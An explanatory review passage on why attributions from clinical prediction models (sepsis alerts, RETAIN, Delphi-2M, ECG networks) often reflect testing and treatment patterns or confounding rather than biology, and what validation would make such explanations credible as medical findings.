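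Researchers have mistaken patterns of this kind for biology. One study attributed 24-hour variation in critically ill patients' blood glucose to the body clock. Later work found that the variation arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients, according to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, those with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

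A missing value can also tell a model's users how worried doctors were, because doctors may skip a test when a patient looks well. In the pneumonia data, a urea test that nobody had done appeared as 0, and the readable model lowered the risk for those patients, probably because doctors had thought they looked well. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) criticises a sepsis model whose developers replaced missing values with −9,999. Lactate rises in severe sepsis, so this impossibly low value would look reassuring. In the paper's own training data from an emergency department, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis.

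They warn that such a model could make a missed diagnosis worse. If a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no lactate test, the model returns a low risk, which may reassure the doctor and delay the test further. To avoid this, Prasad and colleagues built a model from age, sex and measurements available for nearly every patient on arrival. Its AUROC was 0.77 on held-out patients. A version that also used the answers to three yes-or-no questions and whether the patient had a major long-term illness reached 0.83.

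Many developers deliberately give their models the pattern of testing. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, give a recurrent network the time since each measurement, the number of measurements so far and the recent rate of note-writing. On MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, the network predicted death after the first 72 hours with an AUROC of 0.886. Filling the gaps with estimates does not fully hide the pattern. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a transformer that estimates missing results for 39 laboratory tests, and notes that the prediction model could still partly recover which tests staff had done.

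An attribution can combine the effect of ordering a test and the effect of its result in one number. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the risk if anyone has measured lactate, and another 0.05 for each mmol/L above 2. For a patient with a lactate of 2.4, it adds 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A display showing "lactate 2.4: +0.12" describes the model correctly, but five-sixths of that amount comes from a doctor's decision to order the test.

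### How an antibiotic can explain a sepsis alert

Treatment orders reveal even more about the outcome when researchers use them to define it. No single test identifies sepsis, so researchers usually infer it from several entries in the record. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, use a standard definition called Sepsis-3, which requires organ function to worsen by at least two points on the SOFA scale around the time of a suspected infection. They count an infection as suspected when the record shows a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient who receives no antibiotics cannot count as a case.

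Xia and Yang (2026), in *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis*, also used the Sepsis-3 definition. They trained a neural network on summary variables, not sequences, from intensive care patients with scarred lungs. It had an AUROC of 0.837 on held-out patients. SHAP ranked the SOFA score as the most influential input, followed by antibiotics.

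| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 233 | 96 |
| No antibiotics | 1 | 51 |

Sepsis was present in 71% of patients who received antibiotics and 2% of those who did not, so SHAP may describe the network accurately. But if the ranking were read as a list of causes, antibiotics would be one of the main causes of sepsis, and a doctor could lower the score by withholding them. The top two inputs may also be part of how the outcome is defined. Xia and Yang recognised that both are tied to the management of sepsis and built further models without them, but their main model includes both.

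The same problem can make a model look more useful than it is. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on 77,582 hospital stays. In 84.8% of stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

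| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 |

Before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. Its lower accuracy at that stage may be partly because less data is available early in a stay. However, the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concludes that the model was responding to whether patients had received tests or treatments. An accurate explanation of a late alert would then reflect doctors' decisions, as Kaji and colleagues' attention maps did.

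Developers can reduce this dependence. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before staff appeared to suspect sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Another model, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, lost no accuracy under two of three definitions when the researchers excluded predictions made after orders for cultures and antibiotics. But under Sepsis-3, its AUROC fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order. Removing one sign of suspicion may leave others, so researchers have to check several before they interpret an attribution as a fact about the patient's body.

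### Two drugs added to one record

The medication experiment with RETAIN shows the same difficulty in a sequence model. Choi and colleagues took the record of the heart failure patient whose visits they had also reversed, added antiarrhythmics (which steady the heartbeat) and anticoagulants from day 219 onwards, and ran the model again. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165, a 16% drop in the odds. The drugs had negative contributions, and the positive contributions of the irregular heartbeat and valve disease at the last visit shrank. Choi and colleagues wrote that this suggests proper medication can help the patient reduce the risk.

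The experiment supports a claim about the model, but at least five causal structures in patients could produce the same two numbers. In the table, an arrow means "affects".

| Causal structure | How it could arise | Data that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs → less heart failure | The drugs protect the heart | Outcomes of otherwise comparable patients who did and did not start the drugs |
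| Drugs ← better general health → less heart failure | Doctors avoid anticoagulants in frail patients who might bleed | Frailty, kidney function and past bleeding before the prescription |
| Drugs ← specialist care → other treatment → less heart failure | A heart specialist prescribes these drugs and also treats high blood pressure | The prescriber, all other drugs, and blood pressure over time |
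| Drugs → fewer recorded diagnoses | A doctor blames breathlessness on the known heartbeat problem and does not record heart failure | Heart scans of all patients, whatever their recorded diagnoses |
| Drugs → more clinic visits → selection for the study | Regular checks make treated people without heart failure more likely to qualify as controls | The same analysis on all patients instead of selected controls |

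The last structure could arise from how Choi and colleagues chose their controls. Each control needed a clinic visit within the 30 days before the matched patient's diagnosis, or at any time after it. People on anticoagulants often need regular checks, so those without heart failure may have met this requirement more easily than untreated people who also had no heart failure.

Confounding by general health could produce exactly the same result. A well-trained model estimates P(outcome | record), the share of patients with a given record who have the outcome. Choosing a treatment requires P(outcome | do(drug)), the share who would have the outcome if doctors gave everyone the drug. Suppose that without the drugs, heart failure develops in 40% of frail patients and 15% of others, and that the record does not show who is frail. The following three populations are invented.

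| True effect of the drugs | Frail patients among untreated, treated | Heart failure among untreated, treated | Heart failure if the untreated had taken the drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's risk by 3.1 points | 39.0%, 39.0% | 24.7%, 21.7% | 21.7% |
| None | 39.0%, 26.6% | 24.7%, 21.7% | 24.7% |
| Raise everyone's risk by 2 points | 39.0%, 18.6% | 24.7%, 21.7% | 26.7% |

A model trained on any of these populations would make the same two predictions and give the drugs the same negative attribution. Retraining the model or testing whether the attribution is faithful to it could not reveal whether the drugs help, do nothing or cause harm, because the model had no data on frailty. Confounding can also make a drug look harmful, as with noradrenaline.

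Even without confounding, editing a record is different from treating a patient. Choi and colleagues left the rest of the record unchanged, including the heart problems recorded at later visits. If the drugs had changed the course of the illness, some of those entries might have been different or absent. The experiment therefore leaves out any benefit or harm that would have appeared in later entries.

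The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. About 12% of the people in the study had heart failure, because Choi and colleagues selected several controls for each case. The 3,884 cases were only 1.5% of the 263,683 patients in the source data. If those patients included no other cases, a rough correction that ignores the matching lowers the two predicted risks to 3.5% and 3.0%, a difference of about half a percentage point instead of three.

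### Disease histories in a much larger model

More data reduce random error but do not remove these biases. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced Delphi-2M, a transformer trained on the disease histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research study. Its inputs are a person's diagnoses, the age at which each first appeared, sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use. From these, it predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and death. Its average AUROC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76.

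The researchers used SHAP to measure how each earlier diagnosis affected later predictions. For one person, a series of digestive diseases raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors diagnosed it at age 68. The cancer diagnosis then raised the predicted rate of death almost ten thousandfold. Across 100,639 people, most effects were increases, and they were usually strongest between diseases of the same broad type, such as mental disorders.

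Some of these patterns hold up as associations. The attributions showed that cancer raises the risk of death for years, whereas the effect of septicaemia (infection of the blood) fades quickly. A conventional survival analysis of the same data gave the same result. But the attributions don't establish the direction of cause. The influence of one disease on another was often about as strong as the influence in reverse. Shmatko and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal representation, which places diseases that occur together close to each other. In the pancreatic cancer case, the undiagnosed tumour may have caused some of the digestive problems that appeared to raise the risk.

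Other attributions reflect how UK Biobank collected its data. Diagnoses came from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the participants themselves, but not every source was available for every person. If someone's hospital records were missing, so were the diagnoses that usually come from hospitals. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and for diseases recorded only in hospitals, it predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. A hospital record of gallstones could therefore raise the predicted rate of septicaemia partly by showing that the dataset included this person's hospital records. Some of the increase may reflect a real difference in risk, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but the attribution does not separate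 this from the effect of missing records.

Recruitment introduced another bias. Most participants joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. The death rate appears to jump from zero when a person joins. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated information recorded at the same time. Body mass index, for example, was measured at recruitment.

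Shmatko and colleagues also tested Delphi-2M on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later UK data. This suggests that many of the learned patterns apply outside UK Biobank, but we can't tell which ones from an average AUROC. They caution against treating the model's time-ordered dependencies as causes that someone could act on to change a person's future health.

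Other researchers are less careful. *BOBM*, a paper on a deep learning model for sepsis, describes SHAP values as statistical associations, but adds that they let clinicians consider both direct causal effects and the effects of proxies. A SHAP value does not show which of the two it measures, so a clinician would need to know that already.

### What an association is good for

Defenders of these explanations can reply that many medical decisions do not depend on causes. A hospital planning its beds needs to know who is likely to stay, and a screening programme needs to find people likely to have a disease. Shmatko and colleagues propose using models like theirs to select people for tests or screening before the usual age and to forecast a region's health needs. A digestive disease could help identify people with pancreatic cancer even if it did not cause the cancer.

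The asthma pattern is useful in this way too. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as correct for health insurers, though not for choosing treatment. Agniel and colleagues similarly defend the timing of tests as informative. A test ordered at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which the record may not otherwise contain.

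This defence holds only while the conditions behind the association last. If hospitals stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, the low predicted risk would become wrong. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on ordering habits might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied the data. An association's usefulness can also depend on who uses it. A manager can use an antibiotic order to estimate how many patients have sepsis, but the doctor who wrote the order learns nothing from it. For Delphi-2M, an association that comes from missing hospital records would be a poor reason to invite someone for screening, however well it predicted diagnoses in UK Biobank.

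Attributions can also suggest research questions. Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd risk curve for heart rate, checked the data, and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as 0, along with the missing values. This would affect any study of heart rate that used those records.

In Caruana and colleagues' curve for age, the risk of death rose gradually through the sixties but had a small jump at 67 and another at 86. They suggest that the first might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement, and that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Either jump could also be an accident of this dataset, so they propose training the model on another sample to see whether the one at 86 appears again.

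## What validation would make an explanation credible as a medical finding

A second sample could show whether the jump in risk at 86 is real, but not what causes it. The validation an explanation needs depends on what researchers want to claim. In a hypothetical example, a team trains a transformer to predict death in hospital for adults with sepsis. Its attributions often highlight platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, and the team writes that "falling platelets over 12 hours drive predicted death in sepsis". The sentence describes the model's predictions, but many readers will take it to mean that falling platelets kill patients. The table lists the evidence that would justify increasingly strong wording.

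| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Believable edits to the platelet counts change the prediction | "This model predicts a higher risk when platelets fall" |
| The attribution vanishes when the network gets random weights | "The attribution depends on what the model learned" |
| Most retrained models respond in the same way | "Models of this kind, trained on these records, usually use falling platelets" |
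| An analysis planned in advance finds more deaths among new patients whose platelets fell | "At this hospital, patients with sepsis die more often if their platelets fall" |
| Other hospitals find the same | "The association holds at several hospitals" |
| Time order, adjustment for confounders, negative controls, an emulated trial and a known mechanism all support the claim | "Treating the fall in this particular way probably prevents some deaths" |
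| A randomised trial finds fewer deaths | "This treatment prevents deaths in patients like these" |

A claim about patients can be true even if the claim about the model is false. For example, falling platelet counts could predict death even if the model ignored them, but the model would then be no evidence that they do.

### Tests on the model

Suppose a patient's platelet count falls from 210 to 126 billion per litre in 12 hours, and the model predicts a 34% risk of death. The team replaces the counts with other believable values, keeps the blood test times the same and runs the model again. The platelet figures here and below are invented.

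| Count 12 hours ago | Count now | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 126 | 34% |
| 210 | 210 | 27% |
| 126 | 126 | 29% |

Holding the platelet count at 210 lowers the predicted risk by seven points, from 34% to 27%. A count that was low all along gives 29%, so two of those points reflect the low level and five reflect the fall. If a count that was low all along had also given 34%, the accurate wording would have been "low platelets". An attribution to the latest count alone could not separate the effect of the low level from the effect of the fall.

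The team would repeat these edits on many patients, since any one patient may be unusual, and check that each new count still fits that patient's other clotting tests.

Next, the team gives the network random weights. If the average attribution to the fall drops from five points to about zero, the attribution depends on what the model learned. If it only drops to four, the method is mostly reacting to the size of the change in the input. Finally, the team retrains the model 20 times. If 16 equally accurate versions respond to falling platelets and four respond to other clotting tests instead, the team can fairly say "usually", and the exceptions suggest that the tests contain overlapping information.

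In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran versions of all three tests on 12 attribution methods. They trained 90 convolutional networks to recognise nine diagnoses from electrocardiograms (ECGs), with ten random starts for each diagnosis. To test faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked 30% of data points with values interpolated from neighbouring points, with a little noise added.

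Arends and colleagues' results for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, show why one test is not enough. Its maps were the most consistent between retrained models, with an average correlation of 0.82. Replacing the points it ranked highest also lowered the AUROC the most, from above 0.95 to about 0.50. Yet its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the researchers randomised the whole network. This may explain part of its consistency, because anything in a map that comes from the shape of the ECG will recur in every model. GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, had a different weakness. Replacing the points it ranked highest left the AUROC at 0.92, so the networks hardly relied on them. The researchers advise treating attributions as exploratory.

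A planted pattern allows a stricter check, because researchers know the right answer. *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs* (AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues, 2019) used a planted pattern with the records of 11,071 American children who had respiratory symptoms before the age of 5. Its models predicted which children would be diagnosed with asthma after the age of 6. An LSTM had an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.702 for logistic regression.

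Their explanation method, contextual decomposition, splits the LSTM's final hidden state h into a part β that comes from chosen visits and a part γ that comes from everything else:

W·h + b = W·β + W·γ + b

The score of the chosen visits is W·β, and the method can score a run of visits together. For one child, the first four visits had the highest joint score, although none of them scored highly alone. An LSTM's gates multiply information from different visits, so separating their contributions is not straightforward and the method needs testing.

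AlSaad and colleagues tested contextual decomposition with an invented diagnosis code. They added a visit with this code to the records of a share p of the children who later had asthma and a share 1 − p of the others, then trained new models. The method always ranked the artificial visit first when p was 1 and the code identified the asthma group perfectly, but never when p was 0.5 and the code was uninformative. This shows that the method can find a very strong pattern in a single visit. A gradual fall in platelets would be much harder to find. Because the test used newly trained models, it also cannot confirm an explanation of the original model.

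### Tests on new patients

An attribution map usually suggests many patterns. If a team tests 40 of them and none is real, about two will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. The platelet team therefore writes down one hypothesis before opening new data. It defines a fall in platelet count as a drop of at least 30% between two counts taken 12 hours apart, defines the outcome as death in hospital after the second count, and lists the variables it will adjust for.

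The comparison group has to consist of patients who also had two counts, because repeat testing itself reflects doctors' concern.

| Platelets over 12 hours | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by at least 30% | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Steady, rising or a smaller fall | 3,200 | 640 | 20% |

The odds of death are 1.71 times as high after a fall. A logistic regression that adjusts for age, the site of the infection and the first platelet count might reduce this ratio to 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 1.62. A survival analysis would also use the time of each death. Unlike an attribution, either method estimates the size of the association and its uncertainty.

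The definition of sepsis could still distort the result. Platelet count determines one of the six organ scores in SOFA, so a patient can meet the definition through a very low count alone, while a patient with normal platelets must have another failing organ. This would make the comparison group sicker and could hide a real association.

Results may differ at other hospitals. Suppose two find odds ratios of 1.30 and 1.42, but a third finds 1.02. If the third gives patients more fluid early on, the fluid may dilute the blood and lower the platelet count even when clotting is normal. The team would then have to limit its claim to hospitals that give fluid in similar ways, or exclude drops in platelet count that dilution could explain.

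AlSaad and colleagues compared their explanations with conventional statistics, but this was not an independent test of this kind. For 5,000 children with asthma, they ranked each child's visits by the odds ratios of the visits' diagnosis codes in a logistic regression. The visit that contextual decomposition scored highest was also the regression's top visit for 60% of the children, and was among its top three for 90%. The children with asthma had about ten visits on average, so choosing a visit at random would pick one of the top three at least 29% of the time.

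The two methods clearly agree more than they would by chance. But both learned from the same database, and many of the 5,000 children must have been in the training set, so any bias in the records would affect both rankings. The patterns were also unsurprising, since nine of the LSTM's ten most common single-visit patterns included an asthma code. The model had largely learned that young children with an asthma diagnosis often have one later. Researchers looking for earlier signs would have to exclude children who already had the diagnosis.

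### How medicine grades evidence for a cause

Guideline panels often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. For the effect of a treatment, randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Panels lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise estimates or conflicting results, and they can raise it for a very large effect or one that grows with the dose. For questions about prognosis, cohort studies can start at high because finding out which patients die more often doesn't require randomisation. The evidence for the platelet association could therefore be rated high while the evidence for the causal claim remained low.

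In 1965, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed a less formal approach, a list of nine things to consider before calling an association causal: strength, consistency across studies, specificity, time order, whether risk rises with dose, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. Hill did not mean the list as a scoring system, and a confounded association can still have several of these features. For example, severe infection could produce a strong and consistent link between platelets and death, with more deaths after larger drops in platelet count, even if the drops did not contribute to the deaths.

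Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much evidence of mechanisms should count. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) objects to evidence-based medicine's usual ranking of statistical trials above evidence of mechanisms, and argues that grading schemes should treat the two as complementary. Two of its co-authors, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, had proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism that can explain it. Williamson defends this thesis in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, but accepts that it conflicts with present-day evidence-based medicine.

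The Russo–Williamson thesis is attractive because evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism can each make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from confounding, which a mechanism helps to rule out. A real mechanism may have little overall effect because another opposes it, and a correlation in patients shows the net result. Critics reply that one kind of evidence is sometimes enough. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, argues that defenders of a strong version of the thesis must deny a plausible counterexample. Defenders can respond that the thesis requires only that some mechanism exists, not that anyone knows its details. A very good trial might establish the existence of a mechanism as well as a correlation, by leaving no other explanation for the difference between the groups.

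An attribution measures how far a model's prediction moves, and most methods calculate it without using the patients' actual outcomes. Supporters of explanations could argue that it still supplies part of the evidence of correlation, because the model learned from thousands of patients and, if it predicts deaths accurately in new ones, its inputs must contain information about who dies. But even an accurate model could respond strongly to falling platelets when patients' outcomes don't support that response.

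The team could also run a related test that uses outcomes, by shuffling the platelet trends among new patients and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. A drop in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.80 would show that the trends contain information about death and that the model was using it. That would be evidence that the trends correlate with death, but it would not give death rates.

The case for treating attributions as evidence of mechanism is weaker, because they describe steps in a calculation rather than in the body. Researchers can still use them to decide where to look for a mechanism. Mengaldo (2025) argues that explainable AI can support scientific discovery in this way, but that human reasoning remains vital. This use seems more promising for ECGs, where each stretch of the signal corresponds to an electrical event in the heart, than for health records, where the highlighted entry may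 be a doctor's order.

### From an association to a treatment

Platelets that fall after the heart and kidneys have begun to fail may be a result of that failure, so the platelet team checks what happened before the first count. If many patients were already in shock, the team adjusts for lactate and organ scores from before the fall, which might lower the odds ratio from 1.35 to 1.12, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.35. The team should not adjust for organ failure that began after the fall, because if the fall caused some of that failure, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

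Because a fall in platelets is not a treatment, researchers who ask whether it causes deaths have to name an intervention that would prevent or reverse it, such as a platelet transfusion. They can then use target trial emulation. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes the method in two steps set out by Hernán and Robins. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, then imitate each part of it with existing records.

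| Part of the protocol | Platelet example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with sepsis whose count has fallen by at least 30% in 12 hours, to below 50, and who are not bleeding |
| Treatment strategies | Transfuse platelets within six hours, or only if bleeding starts |
| Assignment | Random in the ideal trial; in the records, adjustment for whatever influenced the doctors' choice |
| Follow-up | From the moment a patient becomes eligible until day 28 |
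| Outcome | Death from any cause |
| Causal contrast | The difference in risk if every patient had followed one strategy or the other |
| Analysis plan | How to adjust, and how to treat patients who die before the six hours are over |

The last entry prevents immortal time bias. Suppose transfusion has no effect, and doctors plan to give it to 500 of 1,000 patients at hour six. In each half, 50 patients die before hour six and another 100 die later, so the death rate is 30% in both. If an analyst mistakenly counts everyone who died early as untransfused, the death rate appears to be 22% among transfused patients (100 of 450) and 36% among the rest (200 of 550), which makes transfusion look beneficial.

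A well-designed emulated trial might find that 45% of transfused patients died, compared with 35% of the others. Doctors tend to transfuse the sickest patients, so adjusting for how sick patients were might change these figures to 38% and 37%. The team can then check for remaining confounding with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. Lactate measured an hour before the transfusion decision would work, as long as the team left it out of the adjustment. If lactate is still higher in the transfused group after adjustment, the groups were not comparable and the estimate is suspect.

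Even a careful emulation depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* reviewed 200 such studies and found that they often left out necessary information. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item reporting guideline, published in 2025, under which researchers should specify each part of the target trial and how they imitated it. The guideline also encourages them to state the assumptions behind a causal interpretation.

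Knowing the mechanism would help the team decide which treatment to test. Severe infection can set off clotting in small blood vessels throughout the body, which uses up platelets and deprives organs of blood. If this clotting causes the deaths, transfusion would not stop it and may supply material for more clots. A low platelet count also makes bleeding more likely, and transfusion could reduce that risk. The attribution to platelets fits both mechanisms, but they call for different treatments.

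If a randomised trial found that 360 of 1,000 transfused patients died, compared with 370 of 1,000 others, mortality would be one percentage point lower with transfusion, with a 95% interval from about five points lower to three points higher. The team could conclude that transfusion has no large benefit in these patients, but not that falling platelets are harmless, because a drug that stopped the clotting might still save lives. In a real trial of premature babies with low platelets, transfusing at a higher count led to more deaths or major bleeding, so raising a patient's platelet count can do harm even though a low count predicts death.

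### Findings that began with an explanation

The best attempts to turn explanations into medical findings use ECGs and photographs of the eye. Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, trained a network on ECGs from 8,939 Danish adults and tested it on 6,667 from another Danish study. It identified a person's sex with 89% accuracy, which cardiologists can hardly do from an ECG. The researchers then used a version of GradCAM to draw what they call attention maps, although the maps don't use attention weights. The maps highlighted the QRS complex, especially the downward slope after its main peak (the R wave), and the researchers proposed this slope as a new marker of sex.

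Blanking out the QRS complex lowered the network's accuracy from 88.8% to 62.4%, while blanking out two other waves lowered it to 87.5% and 79.8%. These results support the claim that the network relied on the QRS complex, but not the narrower claim about the slope.

The second check was a logistic regression on the duration of the QRS complex and the heights and timing of its waves, from which one can infer the slope. It was 73% accurate, compared with 69% for duration alone. The added measurements raised accuracy by only four of the 20 percentage points that separate duration alone from the full network, and they include more than the slope. Hicks and colleagues also chose these measurements after seeing the maps, and they describe the regression as post hoc. GradCAM performed poorly in tests by Arends and colleagues, which is another reason for caution, although those networks had different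 tasks.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, separated the explanation from the evidence more clearly. They too studied sex, this time in photographs of the retina. They used the maps only to form exploratory hypotheses, at a stage their abstract calls "Inspiration" (reproduced in MindBlog, 2023). They later taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance at telling male from female eyes, and afterwards their performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations. This is good evidence of an association because it compares the doctors' answers with each person's actual sex and no longer depends on the network.

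Many studies of the retina stop at a much earlier stage of validation. The review *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* finds that several never formally checked whether the highlighted regions matched damage to small blood vessels.

A team led by Ziad Obermeyer has come closest to a finding that matters for treatment, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. The team trained a network using more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs to predict sudden cardiac death. In the 2.2% of patients it rated high risk, the annual rate of sudden cardiac death was 7%, compared with 4.6% among patients flagged by the standard ultrasound measurement. The network's predictions also held up on data from the United States and Taiwan.

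To see what was unusual about the high-risk ECGs, the team trained a second network to alter a low-risk patient's ECG step by step until the first network rated it high risk. Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a slight slurring of the signal in one lead was new to the medical literature. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle scarring, which could disturb the heart's electrical signals in this way.

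The team has a possible correlation and a possible mechanism, but both need more work. The American and Taiwanese data tested the network's risk score, which uses much more than the slurring. Obermeyer calls the link with scarring preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. Sumeet Chugh, an outside cardiologist, told the magazine that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for implanted defibrillators.

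Independent teams rarely seem to confirm findings like these. In all three cases, the team that proposed the feature also ran the tests. Attributions from sequence models of hospital records seem to have produced no comparable discovery that another team has confirmed. One reason may be that a cardiologist can look for a new ECG feature in any patient, while a pattern in a record may exist only where staff order tests in the same way.

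### Reporting standards and the effect on care

Journals could ask for more of this evidence, but the main reporting guideline for prediction models does not. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate such a model. Several would help a reader to interpret an attribution:

- how and when staff measured each input
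- which treatments patients received and how the researchers handled them
- how the researchers dealt with missing data
- how the development data differ from the evaluation data
- the full model or its code, so that other teams can test it

The 27 items in the main checklist do not include an explanation of the model's predictions or a test of one. A paper could follow the guideline and still present an untested heat map as a medical finding. Collins and colleagues describe the items as a minimum and say the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. Researchers who publish attributions could also report the method, the baseline input, the number of retrained models and whether they chose the hypothesis before seeing the data used to test it.

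Evidence that an explanation is true does not establish that showing it to doctors improves care, because they may not do anything differently. A false explanation may also happen to make them more careful. To measure the effect on care, researchers would have to randomise wards or clinicians to see either the risk score alone or the score with its explanation.

If such a trial measured deaths, it would need about 24,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in mortality from 20% to 19%, and more if it randomised whole wards. A smaller trial could measure whether clinicians treat the right patients sooner and how often they follow a wrong score. Collins and colleagues list DECIDE-AI as the reporting guideline for early tests in clinical use and CONSORT-AI as the one for trials.
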